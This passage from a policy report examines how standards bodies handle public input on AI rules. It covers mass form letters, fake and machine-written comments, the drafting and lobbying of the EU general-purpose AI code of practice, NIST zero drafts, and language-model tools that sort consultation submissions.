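The political scientist Devin Judge-Lord objects to comparing form letters with technical comments at all. *Policy Influence* notes that the Sierra Club, an environmental group, may send both a long comment from its lawyers and a short form letter from its digital team on the same rule. Both are part of one lobbying effort, so he asks whether the whole coalition got what it wanted. He used software to identify coalitions and coded their success by hand for a random sample of rules. An abstract of the project, *Political Information in Bureaucratic Policymaking*,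 describes a sample of 100 rules with a mass campaign and 100 without.

He found little evidence that campaigns directly make a coalition more successful. Members of Congress were more likely to get involved when groups mobilised the public, and coalitions that mobilised more legislators did better. But legislators disproportionately sided with business-led coalitions, while public interest coalitions ran most of the campaigns. The lack of evidence for a direct effect is hard to interpret because groups choose when to campaign. If they campaign mainly when they expect to lose, campaigns could help them without making them more successful than coalitions that don't campaign.

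Officials sometimes cite the share of comments that support a rule. In 2015 EPA's administrator told the Senate that 87.1 percent of more than a million comments supported the agency's proposed rule on protected waters. Balla and colleagues note that about 90 percent of those comments came from mass campaigns. The Park Service reported an even larger majority against jet skis but allowed them anyway. Without a rule for interpreting these numbers, an agency can cite them only when they support its decision.

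### False and machine-written submissions

The number of comments is evidence of public opinion only if real people sent them. The FCC's 2017 proceeding on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally, drew over 20 million comments. According to Free Press' *Pro Democracy Groups and Leaders Urge Federal Agencies Not to Silence Public*, New York's attorney general exposed a secret effort, funded by the broadband industry, to create a false impression of opposition to net neutrality rules by putting millions of paid-for comments into an FCC docket. Free Press, an advocacy group that supports those rules, worried that agencies would start to treat genuine mass comments like fraud.

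The fraud damaged the docket as evidence of public opinion more than as a source of arguments. If a false comment makes a good point about broadband investment, the point is still worth answering. The Center for Progressive Reform essay cites the FCC's response to comments in its recent net neutrality proceedings as a reasonable example of how an agency can answer expressions of opinion. It also says agencies must filter out false comments and those submitted by automated programs.

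The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, distinguished three kinds of comment in its June 2021 recommendation, *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments*. The recommendation defines mass comments as those that members of the public submit in large volumes, including copies submitted in organised campaigns. Comments are computer-generated if software rather than a human produced their substance, and falsely attributed if they carry the names of people who did not submit them.

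ACUS recommends different treatment for each:

- **Mass comments:** an agency may display one representative copy, but any total it reports should include the duplicates. It should explain what it has left out and, if it can afford to, report the number of duplicates separately.
- **Computer-generated comments:** where feasible, an agency should flag them or store them separately. It should also disclose any that it knowingly relies on in the final rule.
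- **Falsely attributed comments:** people should be able to ask the agency to remove or anonymise comments in their names, even after the deadline. If the agency relies on one that it knows is false, it should keep an anonymised copy in the docket.

ACUS deliberately takes no position on how much weight an agency should give to the number of comments on one side.

ACUS adopted the recommendation before chatbots were in wide use, and its definition of computer-generated comments is now hard to apply. A nurse might tell a chatbot how an AI agent disrupted her hospital's records and send in the letter it drafts. The letter describes her own experience, even though software chose the words. Another person might ask for "a comment opposing section 4" and send the result unread. The two letters may look equally polished, but only the second clearly fits ACUS's definition. A flag based on writing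 style could therefore penalise the lay commenters that an open record is meant to help.

Language models also make false campaigns harder to spot. One person can have a model write thousands of letters that make the same point in different words, and software that groups matching text will miss them. ACUS suggests tests such as reCAPTCHA, which check that a human is submitting the comment but do not establish that the name on it is real.

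Stricter identity checks would help with false names, though they might deter people with good reasons to stay anonymous. For example, an employee of an AI developer may know about failed safety tests that outsiders can't see. Mendelson suggests giving anonymous comments less weight, which would count against that employee. She also mentions a better option for such cases, in which the agency learns the commenter's name but removes it from the public copy.

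### Nine thousand letters and thirty technical submissions

Suppose a draft standard gives developers 30 days to publish a report on any incident in which an AI agent gets around its controls. An advocacy group organises 9,000 copies of a letter asking for three days instead, so that people whose data the agent reached can protect themselves. Thirty other commenters send distinct technical submissions. Twenty of them defend the 30-day limit because early findings about causes are often wrong. Six want three days so that other developers can check for the same fault. Four propose a short notice after three days and a full report after 30. None of the thirty mentions the people whose data the agent reached.

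If the body counts the letter 9,000 times, 9,006 of 9,030 submissions (99.7 percent) favour three days. The warning about unreliable early findings makes up only 0.2 percent of the record, and the two-stage proposal almost none of it. The result also depends on the size of the advocacy group's mailing list, so a rival group with a longer list could reverse it.

Counting the letter once reverses the majority, so that 20 of 31 submissions favour 30 days. The argument about affected people stays in the record, but it looks as if only one person made it. Staff may also lose anything that individual senders added to the standard text, such as an account of how an earlier incident affected them.

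Leaving out the letter hardly changes the tally, since 20 of 30 submissions favour the longer limit, but it removes the only argument about the people affected. Someone reading only the tally would not notice the loss, because six other submissions still ask for three days.

The body can avoid choosing among these methods if it records how many copies it received separately from the argument they make:

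| Request | Reason | Distinct texts | Copies received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three days | Affected people can protect themselves | 1 | 9,000 |
| Three days | Other developers can check for the same fault | 6 | 6 |
| Thirty days | Early findings are often wrong | 20 | 20 |
| Short notice, then full report | Gives an early warning and time to investigate | 4 | 4 |

EPA already records much of this when it posts one copy of a campaign letter with the number received, and ACUS's advice on mass comments allows the same approach. This approach also limits the damage from fraud. If half of the 9,000 letters were fake, the count would fall to 4,500, but the merit of their argument would not change.

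The table doesn't show what the body should do about the 9,000. Under Coglianese's principle, staff would weigh the letter's reason and ignore the number of copies. The letter probably meets all five of Mendelson's criteria, so she would have the body look further, perhaps by asking people affected by earlier incidents what they could have done with three days' notice. Both approaches might well lead to the two-stage proposal, because it addresses both the letter's concern and the worry about early findings.

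They would be more likely to diverge if the letter said only that the public deserves to know sooner. That is a value judgment, which staff can't settle by checking facts. The number of copies would then be the main evidence of how widely people share the view, so the body should find out how many people the organisers asked. Nine thousand replies from a list of 20,000 suggest strong feeling among those members, but the same number from a list of two million suggests that most members did not care enough to reply.

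## The case for settling standards in expert and stakeholder groups

Public comments arrive after a standards body has written its draft, however the body counts campaign letters. Supporters of expert and stakeholder groups think this is a bigger problem than the volume of comments. They would consult the people concerned before drafting begins, or have a small group write the draft with those people's help. A single comment period also works badly for fast-moving technical questions, because the technology may have changed by the time staff have read the comments.

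Group meetings also let staff ask the people behind two apparently conflicting proposals for the same provision whether they mean the same thing, whereas staff who only read the proposals have to guess.

### Consulting before there is a draft

In *Democratizing Rule Development*, Sant'Ambrogio and Staszewski argue that US agencies make many of their most important decisions well before they publish a proposed rule. By then, an agency has chosen which problems to deal with, decided which solutions to consider seriously, and drafted the details of one. Officials who have put that much work into a proposal are reluctant to change it, especially when a large change would mean taking comments again.

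Agencies most need outside information in these early stages, when they are also most willing to consider alternatives. But the people who reach them then tend to come from well-organised groups. Sant'Ambrogio and Staszewski list those usually missing, including the people a rule is meant to protect, smaller companies, local and tribal governments, independent experts, and people who know the problem from experience.

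The two law professors interviewed dozens of officials for an ACUS study and found that many agencies already consult the public before proposing a rule, but not very systematically. Most of these opportunities are open to anyone who volunteers, which does little to bring in the missing groups. They want agencies to work out what information they lack and who has it, approach those people directly, help newcomers take part, and provide someone to represent the public interest. They would also keep the comment period.

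Their point about timing fits Wagner's air toxics figures, in which industry had far more contact with EPA before the proposal than public interest groups did. The figures also suggest that early consultation favours industry if an agency waits for people to get in touch. The benefit for everyone else therefore depends on the targeted outreach, which takes staff time and money a small standards office may not have.

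In the incident-reporting deadline example, staff could have spoken to a few affected people before anyone wrote "30 days" into the draft. Those people's argument could then have reached the record without a mass campaign.

### Settled and leading-edge questions

Early consultation does not settle which organisation should write the standard. In *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi examined how well traditional standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), could deal with advanced AI, using harmful bias in large language models as a case study. They interviewed 50 people who write AI standards, work for competing institutions or use the standards.

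Roberts and Ziosi conclude that traditional standards bodies should take "trailing-edge" questions, on which experts already largely agree, such as how a company should organise its risk management. "Leading-edge" questions, such as how to test the newest models, should go to faster organisations acting as regulatory intermediaries, which turn general requirements into detailed instructions. For example, a standard might require a company to evaluate its model for bias, while an intermediary specifies the test. The intermediary could then replace an outdated test without reopening the standard. They suggest government AI safety institutes and industry consortia for this role, including MLCommons, which publishes benchmarks for AI performance and safety.

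Roberts and Ziosi's main reason for settling standards in expert and stakeholder groups is speed. An ISO standard takes 18, 24 or 36 months to develop, and developers update their models often in that time. ISO has faster procedures, but Roberts and Ziosi think these are still too slow and that the lighter scrutiny makes corporate capture more likely. Committees also need consensus, which is hard to reach when the science is unsettled or the parties hold different values. One interviewee said that a standard based on an American test for discrimination in hiring would be illegal to use in Britain.

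Some interviewees had also seen wider participation slow a committee down. Many newcomers could not attend consistently, so new people kept joining and reopening questions the committee had nearly settled. An open docket doesn't have this problem, because a late comment doesn't stop other commenters from finishing theirs.

The proposed division would probably produce usable tests sooner, but designing those tests also involves value judgements, such as deciding what counts as a failure in a test for bias. Roberts and Ziosi say that the newer organisations work more closely with AI companies than traditional bodies do. These organisations generally don't owe outsiders anything like ANSI's written reply to each objector. A member of the public could therefore be entitled to an answer about the general standard but not about the test used to decide whether a model passes. Roberts and Ziosi also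 caution that they did not design their case study to represent every area of advanced AI.

### How the EU drafted its code of practice

The EU combined early consultation with a small drafting group when it wrote its code of practice for general-purpose AI. In July 2024, before there was any draft, the European Commission's *Commission launches consultation on the Code of Practice for general-purpose Artificial Intelligence* (2024) invited views from developers, other businesses, civil society, copyright holders and academics. The AI Office then appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups:

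- transparency and copyright
- identifying and assessing systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms from the most capable models
- technical measures to reduce those risks
- governance of those risks inside companies

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) says that the AI Office chose the chairs for their expertise, experience and independence, including a lack of financial interests. The chairs wrote the text themselves. Unlike a traditional standards committee, they did not need consensus, so they could adopt a rule that most participants opposed.

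Anyone could respond to the first consultation or read the later drafts, but the invitation to comment on those drafts went only to registered participants and observers. The timetable was:

| Stage | Opened | Closed | Days to comment | Submissions | Days from closing to next text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation before drafting | July 30, 2024 | September 18, 2024 | 50 | 427 | 57 |
| First draft | November 14, 2024 | November 28, 2024 | 14 | 354 | 21 |
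| Second draft | December 19, 2024 | January 15, 2025 | 27 | 336 | 55 |
| Third draft | March 11, 2025 | March 30, 2025 | 19 | about 158 general forms | 102 |

The three drafts were open for comment for a total of 60 days, while NIST has allowed 90 days for its single draft on uplift. The longest of the three periods ran over Christmas and New Year.

The chairs had little time too. At ten pages each and three minutes a page, the 354 submissions on the first draft would take 177 hours to read, or just under 14 hours for each of the 13 chairs. That was possible in the 21 days before the second draft, but in that time they also had to compare the proposals, choose among them and rewrite the code. The chairs say in the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) that, because time was short, they focused mainly on clarifying the text, adding essential details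 and refining their approach.

The general feedback form drew about 229 responses on the second draft and 158 on the third, a fall of 31 percent. The figure for the third draft comes from a researcher's correspondence with the Commission on AsktheEU, a website for requesting EU documents. Participants may have been tired or had fewer objections left. There was also a separate form on risk assessment, but adding the two totals could count an organisation twice if it filled in both.

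Sources also disagree about how many people took part. The European Commission's page on the process, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, reports nearly 1,000 participants at the opening meeting in September 2024, all of them eligible respondents to its call for participants. *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (IDPC, 2025), a notice from Malta's data protection regulator, says "over 1,000 stakeholders" provided input. *The GPAI Code of Practice* (Gil Gasiola, 2025) gives more than 1,400 stakeholders but doesn't say whether these are people or organisations, or whether they include everyone who answered the first consultation. None of these figures counts submissions, for which the largest available total in any round is 427.

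### What happened to the provision on discrimination

One dispute was over whether developers of the most capable models should have to check for large-scale illegal discrimination. *Coded for Privileged Access*, by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, traces it through interviews with insiders and confidential lobby papers.

The first draft of the code classified systemic risks. The second separated those that developers had to assess and reduce, such as nuclear risks and loss of human oversight, from optional "additional risks for consideration". Google and Microsoft asked, in identical wording, for large-scale illegal discrimination to be moved from the mandatory list to the optional one. They also argued that the code's requirements went beyond the AI Act. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a rights organisation that took part in the process, objected that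 risks to fundamental rights were already optional under the new structure.

The third draft also made it optional for developers to consider discrimination. They would do so only if they could reasonably foresee it and it was specific to the model's "high-impact capabilities", the abilities that set the most advanced models apart. Van der Geest complained that developers would decide for themselves what was foreseeable. Eight current and former members of the European Parliament expressed "great concern" to the Commission.

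The final code kept discrimination off the mandatory list. According to Gil Gasiola, the risks that developers must always assess are:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
- loss of control
- cyber offences
- harmful manipulation

The law firm Gilbert + Tobin calls the result a compromise, because developers must also compile their own list of other risks that could be systemic, considering a broad set of factors. That list could include discrimination, but developers decide whether it does.

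According to Gilbert + Tobin, the drafters reasoned that companies use general-purpose models in many ways the developer doesn't know about, so the company that builds a particular product should be responsible if the product violates human rights. This reasoning applies well to a recruitment firm that uses a model unfairly, but less well to bias the model learned from its training data. Roberts and Ziosi point out that systems built on a model repeat such bias, so it can do harm on a much larger scale. Ziosi was a vice-chair of the working group on risk assessment, so the drafters probably knew this argument, but the chairs had no duty to answer it, unlike a US agency making a binding rule.

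The order of events is consistent with successful lobbying but doesn't prove it, because the chairs could have reached the same result by interpreting the AI Act. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights, which supports the advocacy group Article 19. But the definition covers only risks specific to high-impact capabilities, and much weaker models can also discriminate, which supports the companies.

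Developers won other changes between the second and third drafts. For example, the third draft asked them to make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information, instead of carrying out copyright "due diligence" on third-party datasets. But the final code requires developers of models with systemic risk to allow external evaluators, a provision that the industry had resisted and that Gil Gasiola calls controversial. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told IAPP that developers had obtained "important concessions" but that he and his colleagues had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright (*European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*).

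### Complaints about access and time

Developers could talk to the chairs in workshops that other participants could not attend. The first took place on October 23, 2024, three weeks before the first draft appeared. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that 15 US companies made up nearly half of those invited to the workshops.

The other 350 or so organisations joined working group meetings and plenaries, where they submitted questions in advance and voted on them. The AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. Participants could not unmute themselves or write comments during these meetings. Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said that participants never received the minutes of the developers' workshops, despite a promise to share them. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. According to van der Geest, the organisers told them at that point that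 only minor changes were still possible.

At a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, Google made the opposite complaint, that other stakeholders heavily outweighed the developers. Developers were a small minority of participants, but they had more chances than the others to speak directly to the people writing the text.

Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, reports the reply of Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier, who denied any "structural favouring" and said that all participants could engage through the same channels. This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own page on the process, which describes the workshops as additional to developers' participation in the plenary. A better defence, also on that page, is that developers are the main parties the code addresses. The Act also treats developers differently. The AI Office may invite them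 to participate in drawing up a code, while civil society, academics and other companies may "support the process". These are good reasons for the chairs to meet developers often, but they don't explain why other participants could not read the minutes.

Many participants also complained about the deadlines. They had to apply to speak about a document before they had seen it. The European Writers' Council complained to the responsible commissioner about a "rushed procedure". Short deadlines were particularly hard on civil society groups, which often had only one or two people to follow the whole process.

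The code's chairs largely agreed that time was short. They said in the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) that they had not had enough time to develop detailed proposals, and in the third draft that they would need more time for consultation and deliberation. The AI Act had set a deadline of May 2, 2025, nine months after it came into force, and the final code appeared more than two months late.

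The delay may not have helped everyone equally. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, an opinion article from the end of June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) claim that the Commission gave a few leading US companies bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. Nemitz had been a director at the Commission, but the article argues for a stricter code, and its claim needs to be confirmed from the record of those meetings.

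A further complaint concerned the contractors that helped the AI Office process the submissions: the consultancies Wavestone and Intellera and the think tank CEPS. Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said they reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafting. Wavestone had won a Microsoft partner award, Intellera belonged to a company that works with several large developers, and Google, Meta and Microsoft were paying members of CEPS. Euronews (2025) reported that the two campaign groups were taking a complaint about conflicts of interest to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

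Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the campaign groups consulted, said that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest. There is also no evidence that the contractors distorted a summary. But if the chairs relied on summaries, a participant would have needed to see both the summary and the original submission to discover that their point was missing.

### NIST's zero drafts

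NIST has tried a different arrangement. It collects views from a wide range of people, uses them to prepare a preliminary text called a "zero draft", and passes the draft to a standards committee, which develops it under its own rules. Roberts and Ziosi describe the aims as broader participation and faster standards.

This arrangement deals with part of the problem Sant'Ambrogio and Staszewski describe, because people can comment before the committee has chosen an approach. They also don't have to join the committee. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable taking part in standards work, whereas someone with a single useful point can send it to NIST. The committee starts with a text that already reflects some outside views and doesn't have to read every original comment.

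The weakness of NIST's zero drafts is that the standards committee can change them. If the public persuades NIST to include a strict test and the committee later removes it, the people who asked for the test may not notice. Under ANSI's rules, they would have to object again, to the committee, to get a written reply. Some civil society representatives told Roberts and Ziosi that only full participation would give them meaningful influence. NIST could reduce the problem by publishing its reasons for each main provision of a zero draft, so that a committee such as the one INCITS is running on frontier AI would know why a provision was included before removing it.

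### Where industry's advantage goes

Small groups reduce the reading only if they replace open comment. The EU's chairs received 1,117 submissions before they published the third draft, because each new draft brought another round of comments. At the earlier rate of about half an hour each, reading them would take about 560 hours. A closed group, such as the task group in NIST's consortium that advised on AI incidents, avoids most of this work by hearing from fewer people.

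When a group settles the standards, the choice of its members matters more than the length of anyone's submission. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025) found that civil society organisations supplied only 9 percent of the members of JTC21, the committee writing European AI standards. An equal number of seats would not by itself give them equal influence. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that large technology companies pay experts to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five.

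Large companies have another advantage in international committees. Each country has one vote at ISO, but a company with offices in many countries can place its experts on several of the national committees that decide how to vote. This influence is harder to see than a 300-page submission because the votes appear as the positions of different countries.

However, Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees did not describe the AI industry as uniformly powerful. Several advanced AI companies, including OpenAI, were largely absent from the traditional standards bodies and preferred faster organisations. Sending leading-edge questions to those organisations, where the companies already take part, would give drafters better access to technical knowledge, but they would need independent experts who could challenge it.

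Group decisions can also leave a poorer public record than a docket. The Verfassungsblog (2025) article on the EU code, written while the chairs were still drafting, criticised the process for lacking structured rules. An EU regulation governs how standards bodies develop harmonised standards, but only one article of the AI Act governs the drafting of these codes. The chairs also signed declarations that bar them from disclosing details of the drafting until July 2030 without the AI Office's written approval.

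The researcher on AsktheEU found it hard to reconstruct the process afterwards. In December 2025 he asked the Commission for the list of participants, the workshop minutes and many of the submissions. The Commission did not reply substantively until February, when it asked him to narrow his request to 15 documents, although he wanted to study hundreds of submissions. It later sent several batches of files. In a US docket, he could have read most of the written comments online without requesting them.

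Outsiders can still challenge the finished text. Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act* (2026) reports that an inquiry began in February 2026, after a member of the European Parliament complained that the code exempted developers from keeping some energy-use information that the Act requires. But an inquiry into whether a provision is consistent with the Act will not necessarily show who asked for the provision or what responses the drafters heard.

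Much of this information would take little work to publish during the drafting. Alexander Peukert, one of the two chairs responsible for transparency and copyright, kept a public list of his meetings. Goethe University Frankfurt's *List of meetings held by Professor Peukert* gives the date, place, participants and subject of each one. Similar lists from the other 12 chairs, with minutes of the developers' workshops, would have let participants see which arguments they had missed while there was still time to answer them.

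## The case for having language models read the submissions

The EU's AI Office hired contractors to help it process the submissions on its code of practice. Language models can now do much of the same sorting in hours and at little cost. Supporters argue that a standards body using them could keep its consultation open to everyone, accept long submissions, and still answer every distinct objection.

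In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026), a law professor at Johns Hopkins University, makes this case for US agencies. He argues that agencies need expertise to govern complex technology, but that expertise makes their decisions hard for courts, Congress and the public to follow. Courts have responded by demanding fuller records and explanations, which make the decisions even harder to follow. When EPA revised its limit on fine particles in the air, a single number, the process took three years, drew 700,000 comments and produced a 200-page explanation.

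Wagner would have the parties write less. Caputo would make what they write cheaper to understand, using three layers of software:

- **Explanation:** a chatbot tells people what a proposal would change and who it would affect, citing the documents behind each answer.
- **Help with commenting:** the software asks people how the rule affects them, what they dispute, what evidence they have and what they would prefer. Anyone who wants to send ordinary text still can.
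- **Sorting:** a model groups the comments by the issues they raise, and the agency answers each group of objections.

In the third layer, the agency could weight different kinds of comment differently if it disclosed the weights. Caputo suggests that copies of a form letter could count as evidence of how many people care, but not as separate technical evidence. This is close to recording the number of copies of the incident-reporting letter, 9,000, separately from its argument. If the agency disclosed the weights, outsiders could see them, but someone would still have to choose them, and Mendelson and Coglianese would choose different ones.

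Models could save the most time when comparing rival proposals. Forty proposals make 780 pairs, and a single model can compare them all, a job that is hard to divide among human readers.

Caputo wants people, not models, to make the value judgments. He warns of "values laundering", in which a choice about values passes for a neutral calculation. For a frontier AI standard, a model could list everyone's reasons for accepting or rejecting a test that misses one dangerous ability in twenty, but people would have to decide whether the test is good enough. He also worries that an agency could design its chatbot to favour its own proposal. He would therefore require the chatbot to present credible alternatives with their best supporting arguments, and have an independent body check samples of its answers.

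### Which governments use these tools

The British government has published the most detail about its tools. One of them, Consult, comes from the Incubator for AI, a team in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). According to DSIT's official record of the tool from May 2025, *Consult*, it ran a series of prompts on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The prompts sort responses by whether they agree with the proposal, list the topics in each batch, merge similar topics, reword them neutrally, and assign every response to the topics it mentions. Officials can edit the results.

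Consult sorted responses to a call for evidence by the Independent Water Commission, which reviewed the water industry in England and Wales. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that sorting more than 50,000 responses took about two hours and cost £240, or roughly half a penny each. Even at a hundred times that price per response, sorting the 10,068 submissions on the US AI Action Plan would cost less than £5,000. A standards body with a small budget could afford that, so the main question is whether the results are good enough to use.

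Experts spent 22 hours checking the water results. If that is their combined time, it averages about 1.6 seconds per response, which is too short to have read them all. DSIT announced in *Government built Humphrey AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time* that Consult would soon handle major consultations without officials reviewing every response. The official record notes legal concerns about whether this satisfies the need to read and consider every response properly. In a smaller call for evidence with 800 responses, the Incubator for AI found that the tool identified the main themes faster, but officials still had to read every response to write the full report.

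The team's most detailed test used a consultation on disability benefits. Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) measured agreement with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a tool misses a theme or assigns a wrong one. Consult scored 0.816 against a single reviewer, while two reviewers scored 0.710 against each other. Reviewers saw Consult's answer before giving their own, which probably raised Consult's score.

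The Department for Transport has a separate tool, the Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT), which it developed with the Alan Turing Institute and runs on Google's Gemini models. Think Digital Partners' *DfT turns to AI to tackle consultation data overload* (2026) reports that the department has used CAT on a national transport strategy and on rules for booking driving tests. In a test in the department's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025), people and CAT analysed the same responses separately, and CAT found about 75 percent of the themes that people found. The department therefore has staff read a random sample of responses and correct the list of themes before CAT assigns themes to responses.

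These evaluations mostly cover short answers. CAT had analysed 200,000 responses containing just over 8 million words, an average of about 40 words each. A ten-page submission on agent security may contain a hundred times as many words, with arguments that run across several pages. The water commission's team also reviewed stakeholders' responses manually and in detail, rather than relying on Consult alone for organisations' views.

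American agencies use similar tools. According to Government Executive (2026), Coglianese told a panel that contractors used to photocopy comments, cut them up and sort the pieces into categories, and that language software now sorts comments quickly. HHS's *Analyzing Public Comments on Proposed Rule* describes how the health department used a language model to analyse comments on a proposed rule for Head Start, a preschool programme for low-income families. The model tagged comments by topic, sentiment and intent (such as a question or a suggestion), and drafted a summary of each topic. Policy experts had chosen most of the topics, and programme staff reviewed the comments and refined the summaries. The department has since retired the tool.

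*AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*, published by the Society of Environmental Journalists, reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention also uses generative AI on comments. Former officials warn in the article that courts may overturn rules made with such tools. A post on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog argues that the APA may already entitle the public to learn how an agency used AI in a rulemaking, because agencies must explain the assumptions behind their computer models. Caputo would also require a file on each AI system that records its purpose, test results, monitoring and versions. Courts would then defer to agencies that had audited their tools properly. NIST would face less legal risk when writing voluntary guidance than an agency making rules, but it could still publish such a file.

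In 2023 a Commerce Department agency asked for comments on AI accountability and received about 1,450. Imbue's *Where are the good policy ideas?* attributes 1,262 of them to individuals and 52 to corporations. In an early trial of this approach, Imbue, an AI company that had also commented, used a language model to analyse the individual comments. Imbue's *The need for trust* reports that the company first asked the model to list the concerns in each one, but got more reliable answers from yes-or-no questions. The model also had trouble with comments that used graphics or were not in English.

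Imbue's approach works only for points that someone has thought to ask about. A standards body could use yes-or-no questions to count how many commenters mention job losses, but those questions would not reveal a fault that only one engineer has noticed in a testing method. The body needs to find such points, so it also needs a way to check a model's answers to open questions.

### From files to passages

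*Traceable by Design* (Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to make open-ended extraction easier to check. The researchers built it for the European Commission's consultation on the Digital Fairness Act, a planned consumer law covering issues such as addictive design and hard-to-cancel subscriptions. The Commission received 4,325 responses between July and October 2025, and the researchers processed 4,322 of them.

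The first step is to turn every submission into plain text. Web-form responses need no conversion, but PDFs go through optical character recognition (OCR), which recovers text from an image of the page. OCR sometimes garbles tables or reads across two columns. Bertaglia and colleagues found that the most serious and hardest to fix errors came from converting submissions to text and splitting that text into passages, because a better prompt can't restore words that the model never receives.

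Before running the model, the researchers removed files they did not consider submissions, such as attached academic papers and documents containing only an annex. Their software also deleted footnotes and any page with fewer than 30 words left after cleaning. These rules are sensible for consumer complaints, but a standards body would have to change them because an AI developer may put its test results in an annex and its evidence in footnotes.

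The next step in many systems is to find duplicates, although Bertaglia and colleagues do not describe one. A common method is MinHash, which estimates how much of their wording two documents share. Consider two one-sentence submissions:

- "Developers should report every serious incident within three days."
- "Developers should report every serious incident within thirty days."

Each sentence has nine words and therefore seven three-word sequences, starting with "developers should report" and "should report every". The two sentences share the first five sequences and differ in the last two. That makes nine distinct sequences, so the overlap is 5/9, or about 56 percent.

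Comparing complete lists of sequences would be slow for a large docket, since 10,068 submissions make more than 50 million pairs. MinHash replaces each list with a short set of numbers. A hash function turns every sequence into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same words, and the software keeps only the smallest number for each submission. Each of the nine sequences is equally likely to produce the smallest number overall. The two submissions have the same minimum only if that number comes from one of the five shared sequences, so the chance of a match is also 5/9. With 200 different hash functions, about 111 of the minimums should match, and the share that match is a good estimate of the overlap. Each submission, whatever its length, is reduced to 200 numbers, which the software can sort to find likely copies without checking every pair.

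Two submissions can have nearly identical wording and ask for different things. A campaign letter of 227 words, the average in Balla and colleagues' study, has 225 three-word sequences. Changing a deadline from "three" to "thirty" in the middle of the letter alters three of them, so the two versions share 222 of the 228 sequences found in either, an overlap of 97 percent. If staff treat everything above 90 percent as a copy, they will count a request for the longer deadline as support for the shorter one. Software should show staff the words that differ between near-copies, which would also preserve any personal account a sender has added.

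MinHash also misses campaign letters that a language model has reworded, so some software compares meaning instead. A project for the federal CDO Council, a group of agencies' chief data officers, tested language models for finding both exact duplicates and comments with similar meanings. But thousands of people may hold the same view, so similar meaning doesn't prove that one person wrote all the letters.

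### How a passage filter can lose evidence

Long documents also need splitting, so that each extracted point comes from a passage short enough to check. Bertaglia and colleagues treat each web-form response as a single passage and divide PDFs into paragraphs and list items, keeping the headings above them. Their software then gives each PDF passage a score to decide whether the model should read it:

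score = 0.55 × length + 0.45 × letters − 0.35 × digits

Each component runs from 0 to 1. Longer passages with a high proportion of letters score well, and digits count against a passage. Passages that score at least 0.50 go to the model. Two illustrative passages show how the formula works:

| Passage | Length | Letters | Digits | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary argument | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.440 + 0.405 − 0.035 | 0.81 |
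| Short report of test results | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.275 + 0.225 − 0.210 | 0.29 |

The first passage would pass easily and the second would fail. The formula is meant to remove page debris such as stray numbers and broken tables, but it can score test results much the same way. It may also remove very short statements such as "We oppose section 4", because even a passage made up entirely of letters fails if its length component is below about 0.09.

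The system has a fallback that can keep up to 60 passages per document, so a short submission might lose nothing. But a 100-page technical submission could easily have more than 60 passages of ordinary prose, and then the fallback would probably not help its tables. Nobody has reported running the system on submissions about frontier AI, so the claim that such a filter would drop their test results is an inference from the formula. However, Bertaglia and colleagues say that the score works badly on tables, itemised recommendations and short formulaic statements, and they recommend checking a sample of the excluded passages. The system records every passage the filter skipped, which helps with this check.

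A standards body could also remove the formula's penalty for digits, or skip the filter and pay for the model to read everything. At the prices the British government reports, the second option is probably affordable even for long documents.

### Extracting and grouping the points

The system sends each remaining passage to GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, and asks it to identify the passage's topics. The prompt lists seven topics, such as unfair contract terms, and lets the model create a new one if none fits. For each topic, the model must copy at least one exact quotation from the passage. The model returned nothing for 33.6 percent of the passages it received, which the researchers attribute partly to an instruction to ignore names, signatures and procedural text.

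The full run produced 15,368 topic annotations with 20,951 supporting quotations. Of the extracted items, 88.6 percent fell under the seven topics the researchers started with and 11.4 percent under new ones, including age verification, digital ownership and pressure from payment companies on what shops may sell. A system limited to the original seven topics could easily have missed these.

Because the model processed each passage separately, it also created many labels for similar ideas. Its 1,458 new labels included "Payment Processor Censorship", "Payment Processor Gatekeeping" and "Payment Processor Pressure". The researchers reduced these to 224 by matching some to the preset topics, clustering the rest by similarity, and manually reviewing the rare ones. Combining the three payment labels seems reasonable, but the same procedure could merge the rival designs for verifying AI agents'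 identities into one topic and hide the disagreement between their makers. The public dashboard helps by showing the labels before and after merging.

A more basic limitation is that the system extracts topics, but a standards body has to answer claims. The system may label two developers' submissions "incident reporting" when one developer wants a three-day deadline and the other wants no deadline. For each claim, the model would need to record the change the party wants and the reason given. Consult and the Head Start tool partly do this by recording agreement or sentiment, but a party can support a provision overall and still object to one word of it.

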